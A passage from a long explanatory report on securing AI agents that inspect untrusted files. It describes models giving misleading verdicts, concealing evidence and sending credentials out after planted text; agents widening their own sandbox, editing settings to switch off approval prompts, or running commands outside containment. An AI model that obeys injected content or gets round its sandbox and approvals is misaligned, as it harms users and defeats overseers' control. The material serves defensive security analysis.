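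In all four cases, the agent described the decoy instead of the real program. The same files also misled GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that was not used in the search. It found messages from the real programs that gave it the evidence it needed, but it left them out of its conclusions, and in one case it explained them as leftovers from older code.

These programs were very simple, and the researchers did not test the leading commercial models. They also expected a human analyst to easily notice such a long, unnecessary piece of text. The attack is therefore more dangerous to an unattended agent than to one whose user looks at the code.

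An obvious defense is to filter the tool output before the model reads it. Crawford and McClure (2026), in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks*, tried two filters on 20 adversarial programs. One searched for the special markers that separate turns in a conversation with a model. After a small change to the form of the markers, it missed all 20 programs. The change itself also weakened the attack, and only 8 of the 20 altered programs still misled Qwen3-8B.

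The other filter was a classifier, a model trained to recognise injected text. It detected all 20 attacks in lists of the programs' readable text, but flagged only 15 of 24 decompiled functions that contained an attack. The second result matters more because the agent reads decompiled code to work out what a program does. In the general test set, the classifier raised about one false alarm for every five correct detections.

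Crawford and McClure then used a search to adapt the attack to the classifier. In 13 of 20 cases, the search found text that the classifier rated harmless in the decompiled code but that still misled the agent. The search used the classifier's scores, which an outside attacker might not have, so a private filter may hold up better. Even so, if a filter misses some attacks, an unflagged file may still be misleading.

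### A cover story without an instruction

Filters and labels mostly target text that contains instructions to the agent. In *ALIBI* (September 2026), Choi, Jung and colleagues tested an attack that contains none. They added a passive block of data to malicious programs, falsely describing each program as part of a legitimate security product, and changed some of the file's other details to match. The suspicious features remained fully visible, but the false description offered an innocent reason for them, because security software often watches processes, captures screens and starts automatically.

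The models received a structured summary of each file and rated it benign, suspicious or malicious, or declined to decide. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 35 of 50 Windows samples malicious before the cover story was added, and rated 30 of those 35 benign afterward. Explicit instructions to call the files benign, placed in the same kind of data, changed none of the 35 ratings to benign.

Two other models did better, though the story seemed to affect them as well:

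| Model | Windows files called benign (of 35) | Windows files rated below malicious (of 35) | Linux files called benign (of 40) | Linux files rated below malicious (of 40) |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 31 | 16 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 3 |

The 35 Windows files are those that Gemini had rated malicious, and the other two models had not necessarily agreed. GPT-5.5 Pro gave nine files the same "suspicious" rating with and without the story, so the story cannot explain all 25 of its lower ratings. Its reported confidence did fall even where its rating stayed the same. A lower rating can matter because analysts usually look first at the files marked malicious.

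The Linux results suggest that the attack's success depends on how well the story explains a file's features. Many of the Linux samples resembled programs that take over routers and other small devices, and a story about security software explained their features less well. On the Windows samples, Gemini called 40% of the files benign when they carried only a claim of academic use, against 83% with a basic version of the security story. Claude often resisted the attack by treating the story itself as suspicious, on the grounds that legitimate products rarely contain explanations aimed at someone analysing them.

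Choi and colleagues also tried a more sceptical prompt, telling Gemini that an attacker could control the text and other descriptive data in a file, and that any claims there needed verification. In a new comparison, this cut benign verdicts from 29 of 35 to 15 of 35. All the samples were malicious, so the test does not show how many harmless files Gemini would flag with this prompt.

A rough calculation suggests that such verdicts are weak evidence of safety. In a hypothetical batch, half the files are malicious and all of those carry the story. If a model calls 95% of the harmless files and 30 of every 35 malicious files benign, its "benign" verdict lowers the chance that a file is malicious only from 50% to about 47%. With the sceptical prompt, and the other assumptions unchanged, the chance falls to about 31%. The 95% is also invented, and newer models may resist better, but a user would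 be unwise to rely on either verdict before opening an invoice.

### Why isolation cannot prevent a false verdict

Misleading the model did not require getting past a sandbox in any of these experiments. Any sandbox must let the agent read the file's text to judge it, and no policy can distinguish true statements from false ones. A misled agent then reports its wrong verdict to the user through a channel the sandbox allows.

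A file can mislead the agent no matter who runs the sandbox. Moving the inspection from a container the agent started to a remote virtual machine the agent cannot configure makes the laptop safer, but the model still receives the same text from the invoice and can draw the same wrong conclusion.

Isolation helps with the verdict indirectly by making it reasonable to run the file, since a program's behavior is harder to fake than the claims in its text. Choi and colleagues state that their cover story is not meant to defeat such a run. But malware that detects the sandbox can hide its harmful behavior. Isolation can also protect tools and records kept outside the sandbox. If hostile code takes over the tool that reads the invoice, it can falsify that tool's output, but it should not be able to alter the others. In both cases, the agent gets better evidence but can still misread it.

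### Checks that the file's author cannot talk to

The most useful checks against a false verdict rely on something that persuasive text cannot change. The simplest is to check whether the scanner returned a valid verdict at all, which ordinary software can do. Zscaler advises that a scanner's refusal to analyse a file should trigger further examination and never clear the file. This rule would have handled every refusal in Cohen's test. It should also catch an agent that stops early because of fake error messages like Gaslight's, provided the harness can tell an unfinished analysis from a complete one.

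Conventional detection also still works on these files. SC Media quotes researchers who found that the Hades text did not affect pattern matching, analysis of the code's structure or rules about behaviour. Cohen's sample could be detected without a model because it ran code during installation, although the package supposedly contained only type definitions, which don't need to run anything. Such rules miss new malware that fits none of their patterns, which is one reason people turned to models, so they are better used alongside a model than in place of one.

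Planted text can itself be evidence against a file, since invoices don't normally contain messages to an AI analyst or imitations of a harness's error messages. Cohen recommends treating any attempt to influence the model as evidence about the file, whatever the model concludes. This should work well against crude instructions but much less well against a cover story, which may look like ordinary product information.

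To counter cover stories, Choi and colleagues propose that software check the claims before the model sees them. If a program claims to come from a certain company, the software can check for that company's valid digital signature, then pass the model a field marked "verified", "unverified" or "contradicted". They did not build or test this system. Even a valid signature or an accurate record of origin doesn't show that a file is safe. Zscaler reports that in May 2026 the Shai-Hulud attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages with valid records of origin, because they had hijacked the legitimate publishing process.

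A second model may also help, especially when the first refuses, since several models in Cohen's test analysed the file that Claude would not. It offers less protection against deception, because decoys designed with Qwen3-8B also fooled GPT-OSS-120B. When two models read the same misleading text, their agreement is not independent confirmation and can repeat the error that RARE-Bench found with multiple tools.

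The agent should need stronger evidence to call the invoice safe than to call it suspicious. If it wrongly calls the invoice suspicious, the user loses some time and perhaps phones the supplier, whereas a wrong "safe" leads the user to open a hostile file on the laptop. The agent can therefore raise an alarm on its own judgement, but it should call the invoice safe only if it has evidence that the invoice's author could not simply have written, such as a verified signature together with confirmation from the supplier through a known phone number. Without that evidence, the agent can accurately report only that it found nothing wrong.

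## How can a hostile server or document take over the agent?

A misled agent gives its user a wrong answer, and one that has been taken over also acts for the attacker. An attacker can take over an agent without access to the user's computer, by writing a document, hiding text in a program or setting up a server that the agent contacts.

### The course of a takeover

Suppose the invoice links to a payment page, and the user asks the agent to check that page as well. A takeover would then happen in three steps:

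1. The agent fetches the page, and the harness adds its text to the message list.
2. The model takes part of that text as an instruction and answers with a tool call that serves the page's author.
3. The harness runs the tool call with the agent's own permissions.

If the agent can read the user's documents and send email, the page's author can now do both through the agent. The harness has no obvious basis for blocking the tool call, because the call comes from the same model and has the same form as any other. Anthropic points out that after a successful attack of this kind, the log contains only an authorised request that worked.

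Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, trace the second step to how language models work. A mechanism called attention calculates how strongly each piece of text in the context should influence what the model produces next, and the calculation has no separate term for who wrote the text. Labels such as "user" or "tool output" are also part of the context. Training can teach a model to respect them, but they don't block anything. The researchers conclude that prompt injection is a limitation of the whole design, so nobody can patch it like an ordinary bug. This is a good explanation of why no model is guaranteed to resist prompt injection, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed, and newer models resist them much better.

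A sandbox can act before the first step if its network rules stop the agent from contacting the server. Once the text has arrived, the sandbox cannot act again until the third step, when the tool call tries to open a file, start a program or make a connection. It can then block the action if the policy forbids it and the tool runs inside the sandbox. But it cannot distinguish actions prompted by the attacker from those prompted by the user, so it will allow anything that the user's own work also requires.

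Software can inspect what a tool returns before the model sees it. Anthropic does this in Claude Code and Cowork, and says a small, fast model is enough. The company accepts that the check adds delay and misses some attacks.

A takeover can also outlast the session, because many agents keep notes, memories or instruction files that they reload every time they start. Anthropic expects injected text in such files to become a bigger problem as agents store more. Restoring a virtual machine from a snapshot would not remove the text if the files are in a folder shared with the host.

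### A security agent turned against its user

Agents that test the security of other computers are especially exposed because they connect to unfamiliar servers and run commands. CAI (Cybersecurity AI) is a framework for building such agents. Rynning discovered and reported that a server could take over agents built with it. He then tested the problem systematically with Mayoral-Vilches, who works at Alias Robotics, the company behind CAI.

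In their main demonstration, the researchers asked the agent to examine a web server. The server's first response looked ordinary, but the next page the agent fetched contained a command disguised as evidence of a security flaw. The agent's instructions were to exploit any flaws it found, so running the command seemed to be part of its job. The command would have given the server's operator control of the machine the agent was working on. The agent was ready to run it less than 20 seconds after first contact, when the researchers intercepted it. In another variant, the attack succeeded, and the agent sent its environment settings, including an access key, to the test server.

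CAI had already marked the server's responses as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning suspect that the marking made the text look more trustworthy, though they did not test this separately. In Santos-Grueiro's experiment, by contrast, labels made unsafe proposals less common, but labels alone were not enough in either case.

The full test used 14 variants of the attack, with ten attempts each. Every variant worked at least once, which is the basis for the paper's 100% success rate. Of the 140 attempts, 128 (91.4%) succeeded. The rate ranged from 70% for instructions placed in comments to 100% for the most direct approach. Compromise took about 20 seconds on average.

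The researchers then added a defence with four layers:

- a container in which the agent's commands run
- a check that looks for known injection patterns in web responses and returns an error when it finds one
- a block on writing scripts that contain certain disguised commands
- filters on what goes into and comes out of the model, which combine fixed patterns with an AI model's judgement

None of the 140 attempts succeeded against the full defence, which added an average delay of about 12 milliseconds.

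It is unclear how much the container contributed to this result. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call it the first line of defence, but they did not measure its effect separately. A container does not stop the model from following the page's instructions. It makes the resulting command run in a disposable environment instead of on the user's laptop. That is a large benefit, but the attacker can still take over that environment and reach any keys inside it. Network rules help less than usual here, because the agent has to reach the server it is testing, which the attacker controls. The other three layers are therefore probably the main reason the result was zero.

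CAI's container is also a self-run sandbox, since CAI starts it on command. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that an attacker who escaped the container would defeat this layer.

The zero also warrants some caution because the same researchers designed the attacks and the defence for the same framework, and some of the filters look for patterns that the attacks contained. The result shows that the defence closed the known holes, but it is much weaker evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who rewrites a failed attempt. Repeating each variant ten times does not test new attacks. Crawford and McClure found that a small change to an attack can be enough to get it past a pattern filter. The CAI paper itself gives a similar reason for caution. Its results describe the attacked systems as unprotected, but elsewhere it says that earlier guardrails were on and that the attacks got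 past them.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call the protection fragile and expect new model abilities to open new ways around it.

### Planted text as a defence

The idea of a server that attacks a visiting agent is older than the CAI study and began as a way to protect servers. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presented Mantis, a system that sets up decoy services with obvious weaknesses next to a computer's real ones. When an attacking agent breaks into a decoy, Mantis injects text into the response that a person looking at the screen would not see.

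Mantis acts only after a break-in because ordinary visitors have no reason to exploit a decoy. The researchers also found that agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress towards their goal.

The planted text is designed either to trap the agent in a long series of pointless tasks or to make it open its operator's machine to the defender. The pointless tasks waste the attacker's time and increase the cost of running the model. Mantis was more than 95% effective in experiments with agents based on GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models, all now long out of date. The researchers ran these tests in isolated environments, partly because hacking back raises legal and ethical problems.

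An investigator's agent that probes a criminal's server is in the same position as the attackers in those experiments. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning warn that someone could run a decoy server and collect access keys from one security team after another as the teams' CAI agents connected.

### From a document to the host

In the CAI tests, the agent could already run commands on the machine the attacker was targeting. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) describes an attack that first had to escape a sandbox. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, writes and runs code in a remote sandbox with no internet access when it needs to process a document or do a calculation.

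The ChatMate attack started when a user gave Copilot a malicious document and asked for help with it. Hidden text in the document led Copilot to run the attacker's code. The code escaped the sandbox and took control of the host, a machine in Microsoft's cloud that did have internet access. From there, the attacker could send prompts to the victim's Copilot, read its complete answers and decide what to ask next.

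Control of the host gave the attacker little by itself. Ori Lahav, the researcher behind ChatMate, could not reach other customers' containers and at first thought the attack could only steal whatever passed through the sandbox in that session. But Copilot can also read the victim's email, files, calendar and chats, almost none of which enters the sandbox. The escape provided the outside connection, and the attacker reached this data by taking over Copilot, giving it instructions that it carried out with the victim's permissions.

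Lahav reported the flaws to Microsoft in February 2026. According to Rubrik Zero Labs, Microsoft fixed a flaw inside the sandbox on 19 March and the escape to the host in mid-April. Rubrik recorded its demonstration after the fix, so it simulated the connection to the attacker.

Microsoft's own account is narrower and never mentions Copilot. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published on 9 June, concerns a service that runs containers for Microsoft's cloud customers. It confirms that an attacker could break out of a container and gain control of the machine underneath, and it credits Lahav. Microsoft rated the flaw "Critical", with a score of 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. It knew of no attacks using the flaw and considered them unlikely. Customers had to install the fixed version,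 v0.20260213.5, themselves. The advisory is therefore good evidence for the escape, but the evidence for the route from a document through Copilot is Rubrik's account.

ChatMate is evidence that external enforcement is not always enough. Nothing in Rubrik's account suggests that Copilot could change the sandbox's rules, but the isolation still failed because of flaws in the provider's software. The remote design had one clear advantage, since the attacker broke into Microsoft's machine rather than the user's laptop.

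The fix closed this escape but did not end takeovers of Copilot. In *ReLeak*, published on 3 December, Simonovich (2026) described three more ways to steal data through Copilot by prompt injection, none of which required the victim to click anything.

### How well do models resist now?

Models resist injected instructions much better than they did when Mantis appeared. Most of the detailed figures are for Anthropic's Claude models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company. A single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, but the rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Some competing models had higher rates, up to 92%.

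The earlier figures for Opus 4.7, about 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% for 100, also come from a Gray Swan benchmark. If the two tests are comparable, the attack success rate after 100 attempts fell by more than 90%.

According to TechFeed, Claude models did so well on the old benchmark that it could barely distinguish between them, so it was replaced by a harder one with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. On the new benchmark, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 0.5% of single attempts and in 5.5% of cases after 15 attempts. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, the figures were 0.2% and 2.0%. Opus 4.7's figure of 0.1% came from different attacks, so it does not show that Opus 5 is weaker.

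Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says the model's largest gain in agent safety is its resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios in which the model controlled a web browser. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be about 2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card.

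The setting can matter as much as the model, so a low attack success rate in a coding test is weak evidence about how an agent will fare when it clicks through a stranger's website. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer's graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

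Companies are also difficult to compare. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's May 2026 safety documents with those of three competitors. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on one type of tool, Google published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3, and Meta tested its open models on a public set of 97 tasks. Only Anthropic showed how the attack success rate grew with repeated attempts, so much of what the public knows about resistance to persistent attackers comes from one company's reports on its own models.

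### What one success in a thousand means

A 0.1% chance that one hostile invoice takes over the agent can add up to a large risk across the thousands of files a company's agent might inspect. If each hostile file has an independent chance *p* of taking over the agent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.1% and 1,000 hostile files, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

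The weak point of this calculation is the word "independent". The published results make it possible to check the assumption, by using the rate for one attempt to predict the rate for many:

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
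| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.7, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The prediction is too high in every case. For Opus 4.7, rounding could explain the gap, because a true rate of 0.06% would be reported as 0.1% and would predict about 5.8% after 100 attempts. At that rate, 1,000 hostile files would have a 45% chance of at least one success, instead of the 63% implied by a rate of 0.1%. But rounding cannot explain the gap for Opus 4.5, where the prediction is 99% and the reported rate is 63%. That gap is probably because attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and rarely in others, so an attacker who has failed many times is probably working on one of the hard ones. The reported rates are below the prediction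 even though attackers who learn from their failures should push them up.

The 63% is therefore only an illustration, and the real figure for a batch of files could be much lower or higher. If a thousand files came from a thousand strangers rather than one expert, many would probably contain crude instructions that almost never work on a current model. But if one attacker found wording that worked and copied it into every file, nearly all of them might succeed. The calculation still shows why a low success rate per file is not enough protection for an agent that reads hostile material all day, particularly if a single success would expose everything the agent can reach.

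These rates also assume that the instruction arrives in the content the agent reads. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt the researcher had written. The prompt looked like routine work, but it also told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, there was little to mark it as an attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files the agent could read and where it could send data would have stopped the theft. A hostile supplier could try the same trick by sending the invoice with a seemingly helpful prompt for the user to paste.

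## Who can widen or switch off a sandbox that the agent runs?

Limits on file and network access contain a hijacked agent only if the agent cannot lift them. Claude Code is a useful case study because Anthropic documents its sandbox in detail and several of the sandbox's flaws are public.

### What Claude Code's sandbox restricts

Once a user turns the sandbox on, Claude Code runs the agent's shell commands inside it, along with any programs those commands start. The operating system enforces the limits while a command runs. On a Mac, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, a sandboxing system built into macOS. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, a tool that can isolate a program without administrator rights. Claude Code has no sandbox for Windows itself, but Windows users can run Claude Code with the sandbox inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment.

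By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It can read almost everything on the computer, including files containing passwords and access keys, unless the user blocks them. It has no direct network connection. Its requests go through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, which checks each destination against a list that starts empty.

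If the invoice exploits the tool that extracts its text, the attacker's code could read many of the user's private files, but it should not be able to change files elsewhere on the laptop or contact an unapproved server.

The sandbox also blocks writes to some files inside the project folder, mainly those from which Claude Code loads its settings and extensions. A command that could edit them could grant itself new permissions. Users cannot exempt individual files from this block. They can only turn off all the file restrictions, and a project's own settings cannot do that.

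The built-in file reader, file-editing tools and web tools all run outside the sandbox. So do local MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session), which have the user's full access. The built-in tools follow separate permission rules, so blocking a folder only in the sandbox settings does not stop the file reader from opening it.

The sandbox may also fail to start, for example if a Linux computer lacks a required package. Claude Code then runs commands unsandboxed, unless someone has enabled the `failIfUnavailable` setting, which makes it exit instead. This default lets people keep working but is a poor choice for inspecting a hostile file.

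### How a command gets out

When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may ask to rerun it outside. In *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, Plaskett (2026) compared the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and Codex and found that all three had some way out of the sandbox.

In Claude Code, the decision depends mostly on the permission mode. The suggested uses in this table come from Plaskett's summary:

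| Permission mode | Suggested use | Who decides whether a command runs again outside |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Manual | Sensitive work | The user |
| Accept edits | Code that the user is reviewing | The user |
| Auto | Long tasks | A second model |
| Don't ask | Scripts with pre-approved tools | Nobody, because Claude Code refuses |
| Bypass permissions | Isolated containers and virtual machines only | Nobody, because the command runs at once |

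A user who is tired of approving a download tool can tell Claude Code to always allow it, but the same rule also lets the tool run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Users can add another rule to bring the prompt back, but they have to know that they need it.

Users can also list commands that should always run outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns them to keep these entries narrow. If an entry covers a script in the project folder, the agent can rewrite the script and then run it with the user's full access.

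In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, approving a command does not expand what it can reach from inside the sandbox, according to the current guidance. If a command needs another folder or internet address, the recommended fix is to add only that folder or address instead of running the command outside the sandbox. A careless approval should therefore do less damage than one that lets the command run outside. However, the sandbox for Copilot, the agent in VS Code, allows outbound network access by default, while Claude Code's starts with no approved addresses.

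Claude Code users can turn off the retry by choosing strict sandbox mode. The harness then ignores the model's requests to leave the sandbox, and only commands listed in advance run outside it. An administrator can impose this on a whole organisation through centrally managed settings. Claude Code then also ignores anything in a project's files that would loosen the sandbox.

The administrator's control still has gaps, because developers can add exceptions in their personal settings and the administrator can't centrally block most of these. The harness also still starts the sandbox, so the sandbox remains self-run in the sense used here. But a hijacked agent can no longer get an exception by asking for one, which removes the most obvious weakness.

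### The case for fewer prompts

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Code could read files freely but needed approval to change them, run shell commands or use the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them. The company introduced the sandbox partly to reduce this approval fatigue.

The sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%. A user who used to see 100 harmless prompts a day would now see 16. If a hijacked agent added one dangerous request, the user would be more likely to notice it among 17 prompts than among 101.

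The operating system enforces limits on the commands that no longer need a prompt. This is more dependable than having the harness check a command's text to determine whether it is safe. Plaskett lists nine published flaws in Claude Code's checks that could let an action through without the required approval. Shell commands can be written in so many ways that the checking code becomes complicated and sometimes parses a command differently from the shell that runs it.

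Anthropic also released the sandbox software as open source, so outsiders can check how it enforces the rules and use it to confine other programs, such as MCP servers or the whole Claude Code process.

These are good reasons to turn the sandbox on, but it isn't a complete defence. In an older version of its documentation, Anthropic wrote that the sandbox "ensures your system remains secure" even after a successful prompt injection. Anthropic now describes it there as reducing risk and "not a complete isolation boundary", which fits the published flaws much better.

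### How much do approvals protect?

Anthropic's 93% approval figure does not measure the share of dangerous requests that users approve, which matters most. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 93% of them. The figure also covers permission prompts in general, and users may approve requests to leave the sandbox at a different rate.

Users may still well miss a dangerous request. Commands often fail in the sandbox for innocent reasons, so a hijacked agent's request to run a command outside it could look like many that the user has rightly approved. The user also has to understand the command, and Anthropic notes that agents are writing increasingly ambitious ones.

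Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This may be a sensible way to supervise a long coding task, where a mistake takes time to do damage. It is less useful against an attack, because a single command can delete or send a file before anyone reacts.

Auto mode gives the decision to a second model, which does not get tired. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents it as an alternative to the sandbox, which is safe but takes work to maintain because each new capability has to be configured. Anthropic reports that auto mode stops about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted, so about one in six still get through. The figure is also weak evidence of how well auto mode stops attacks, because an attacker, unlike an overeager agent, is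 trying to get past the check.

### When the model supplies part of the policy

Approvals don't matter if the agent can widen the sandbox without asking. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, the model could do this when it named the folder in which a command should run. *CVE-2025-59532*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, explains that versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could let the command write to that folder even if it was outside the user's project.

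A misled agent could therefore have changed any file that Codex itself had permission to change. Network access was still blocked, so the flaw alone did not give a sandboxed command a way to send data out. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.39.0 by basing the writable area on the folder where the user had started the session.

Cursor, an AI code editor, had the same kind of flaw. Its sandbox also let a command write in its working folder, and the agent could choose a folder outside the project. NVD's *CVE-2026-50548* appeared in June 2026, nine months after the Codex entry. It lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, compared with 8.6 for the Codex flaw. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.

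Both companies unintentionally let the model set the policy. The model needed to choose a working folder, and the software reused that choice for a security decision. Plaskett found that flaws in one agent often appeared in another because their developers had made similar design choices. After one product is patched, the makers of other agents may therefore still have the same flaw and not know it unless they check.

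A model can also supply part of the policy by design. In auto mode, Claude Code's model names the internet addresses that each command needs, and the second model reviews them together with the command. An approved list applies only to that command and only while it runs. It cannot unblock addresses that the user has explicitly blocked, and Claude Code refuses such lists if an administrator has locked the set of allowed addresses.

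This is much safer than the Codex flaw because the model's choice is a request that something else must approve. But the protection depends on the second model's judgement. If the invoice leads the agent to request a connection to the supplier's server, the second model has to detect that the address is suspicious.

### When the agent can change its own rules

A sandbox with a strict policy can still fail if the agent can alter the files that hold or enforce that policy. The Cursor flaw was so serious because an agent that could write outside the project could also replace the helper program that applied the sandbox. Later commands would then have run without any limits, even though the user had asked only for an ordinary task.

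*Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws, describes another way to reach the same result. Before writing a file, Cursor checked that the file's true location was inside the project. If Cursor could not complete the check, it wrote the file anyway, without asking for approval. Version 3.0 also fixed this flaw.

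A safer program refuses to act when a security check fails. Claude Code has the same weakness by default, because it keeps running when its sandbox cannot start, but Anthropic chose and documented this behavior, and users can change it.

GitHub Copilot had a related problem in 2025, though the protection involved was an approval prompt, not a sandbox. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that VS Code saved the agent's edits before asking users to keep or undo them, so programs watching those files could act on the changes immediately. One of the files held VS Code's settings, and security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that a hijacked agent could edit it to turn off approval prompts for later actions.

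MITRE's official record, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), calls the flaw "command injection", gives it a severity of 7.8, and lists a fix in version 17.14.12 of Visual Studio 2022. It links to Rehberger's account but doesn't mention settings, so GitHub's explanation is the better evidence of what went wrong.

GitHub's first fix stopped the agent from editing files outside the project. GitHub then added a confirmation step for edits to sensitive files within the project. According to the current VS Code guidance, this step is not guaranteed to prevent changes made by commands or other tools, and automatic approval can bypass it.

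Claude Code's sandbox protected its settings files from the start, but NVD's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) reports that on Linux it did not protect the project's main settings file if the file did not exist when Claude Code started. Malicious code inside the sandbox could create the file and add commands that ran outside the sandbox the next time the user started Claude Code. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2.

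The attacker could have used this flaw without misleading the model. They only needed to run code in the sandbox, for example by exploiting a bug in the tool that opened the invoice. The sandbox would have contained that code during the session, but the code would have escaped at the next restart.

By late 2025, well-designed agents could no longer freely edit their own settings. But *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) highlights Rehberger's finding that two different agents working on the same computer may still be able to edit each other's settings. A list of protected files therefore has to cover every agent on the machine, and whoever writes the list may not know which agents the user has installed. Plaskett's 2026 review shows some progress, since Cursor's sandbox protected several of Claude Code's settings files as well as its own.

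### When a project's settings take effect before the user trusts it

A suspicious artifact may be a whole code repository, and many repositories contain settings for the agents that work on them. Some of those settings can start programs, so Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before working in it. This protects the user only if Claude Code waits for the answer before applying the settings.

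Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of cases in which Claude Code had not waited for the user to trust a project. In the clearest case, Claude Code read the project's settings while starting up and ran a hook that the project's author had placed there. A developer who had downloaded the project only to review it would have run the author's code before being asked whether to trust the project. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's acceptance before reading or running anything from the project's settings.

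Public records describe several flaws of this kind in Claude Code, with different effects:

- Before version 1.0.111, code in a project could run before the user accepted the trust question, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536*.
- Before version 2.0.65, a project's settings could send the user's Anthropic access key to an attacker, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-21852*.
- In a case published in March 2026, a project could select the mode that bypasses permissions, and Claude Code then skipped the trust question, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026).

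In the last case, the project's author had in effect answered the question for the user. Anthropic now advises developers of similar products to treat opening a project as cautiously as a request from the internet.

Even with the fixes, the user has to decide whether to trust a repository before an agent can help find out whether it deserves trust. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* explains that the editor disables agents in untrusted projects. This avoids the danger but also prevents the agent from inspecting the project. By default, Cursor's desktop editor did not ask users whether they trusted a project when Plaskett reviewed it in May 2026.

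Once a user trusts a project, its settings can list commands for Claude Code to run outside the sandbox, unless an administrator or the user has locked the sandbox against such changes. Those commands still go through the usual permission checks. Before version 2.1.285, a project could also re-enable the unsandboxed retry after a user had turned it off in their personal settings. According to Plaskett, vendors generally hold users responsible for choosing to trust a malicious project. That may be fair to a developer who has reviewed the settings, but it is little help to someone who wanted the agent to review them.

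### Bugs and design choices

The three questions about control separate the flaws from the way Claude Code is meant to work:

| Case | Who could write the policy? | Who started the enforcement? | Who could grant exceptions? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Codex CLI before 0.39.0 | The user, but the model could move the writable area | Codex | The agent did not need an exception to write elsewhere |
| Cursor before 3.0 | The user, but the agent could write outside the project | A helper program that the agent could replace | The agent did not need one once it had replaced the helper |
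| Copilot before its 2025 fixes | The user, but the agent could edit the settings | VS Code, through approval prompts | The agent, by turning the prompts off |
| Claude Code before 2.1.2 | The user, but sandboxed code could add a settings file | Claude Code, for shell commands only | Sandboxed code, through commands that ran at the next start |
| Claude Code's early reading of project settings | The project's author | Nobody, because the project's code or settings took effect first | The project's author |
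| Claude Code as designed | The user or administrator, and in auto mode the model with a second model's approval | Claude Code, if the sandbox can start | The user, a second model or a saved rule, unless strict mode is on |

Each flaw gave the agent or the project's author a power that the vendor had not intended. A patch can remove that power without changing how people use the product. The vendors have patched all of these flaws, so users who keep their software up to date are no longer exposed, though similar mistakes will probably turn up elsewhere.

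The last row is different because the program is working as designed. If a hijacked agent asks to run a command outside the sandbox and a tired user agrees, there is no bug to patch. Removing this option stops some legitimate tools from working until someone sets up an exception for them. Anthropic lets users and administrators decide whether to remove it, and Cowork's original virtual machine did not have it.

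Vulnerability databases record bugs but not normally users' mistaken approvals, so they are poor evidence of which problem is more common. They also do not show that attackers have used the bugs. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation for MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026), but it made that assessment about 15 minutes after the entry appeared.

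## What can get out of a sandbox that holds?

A sandbox that the agent cannot change still has to let something out, because an inspection with no output would be useless. The agent writes files, contacts approved addresses and passes text to the user or to other agents. All of these can carry harm out of the sandbox without breaking its rules.

### Files that a program outside later runs

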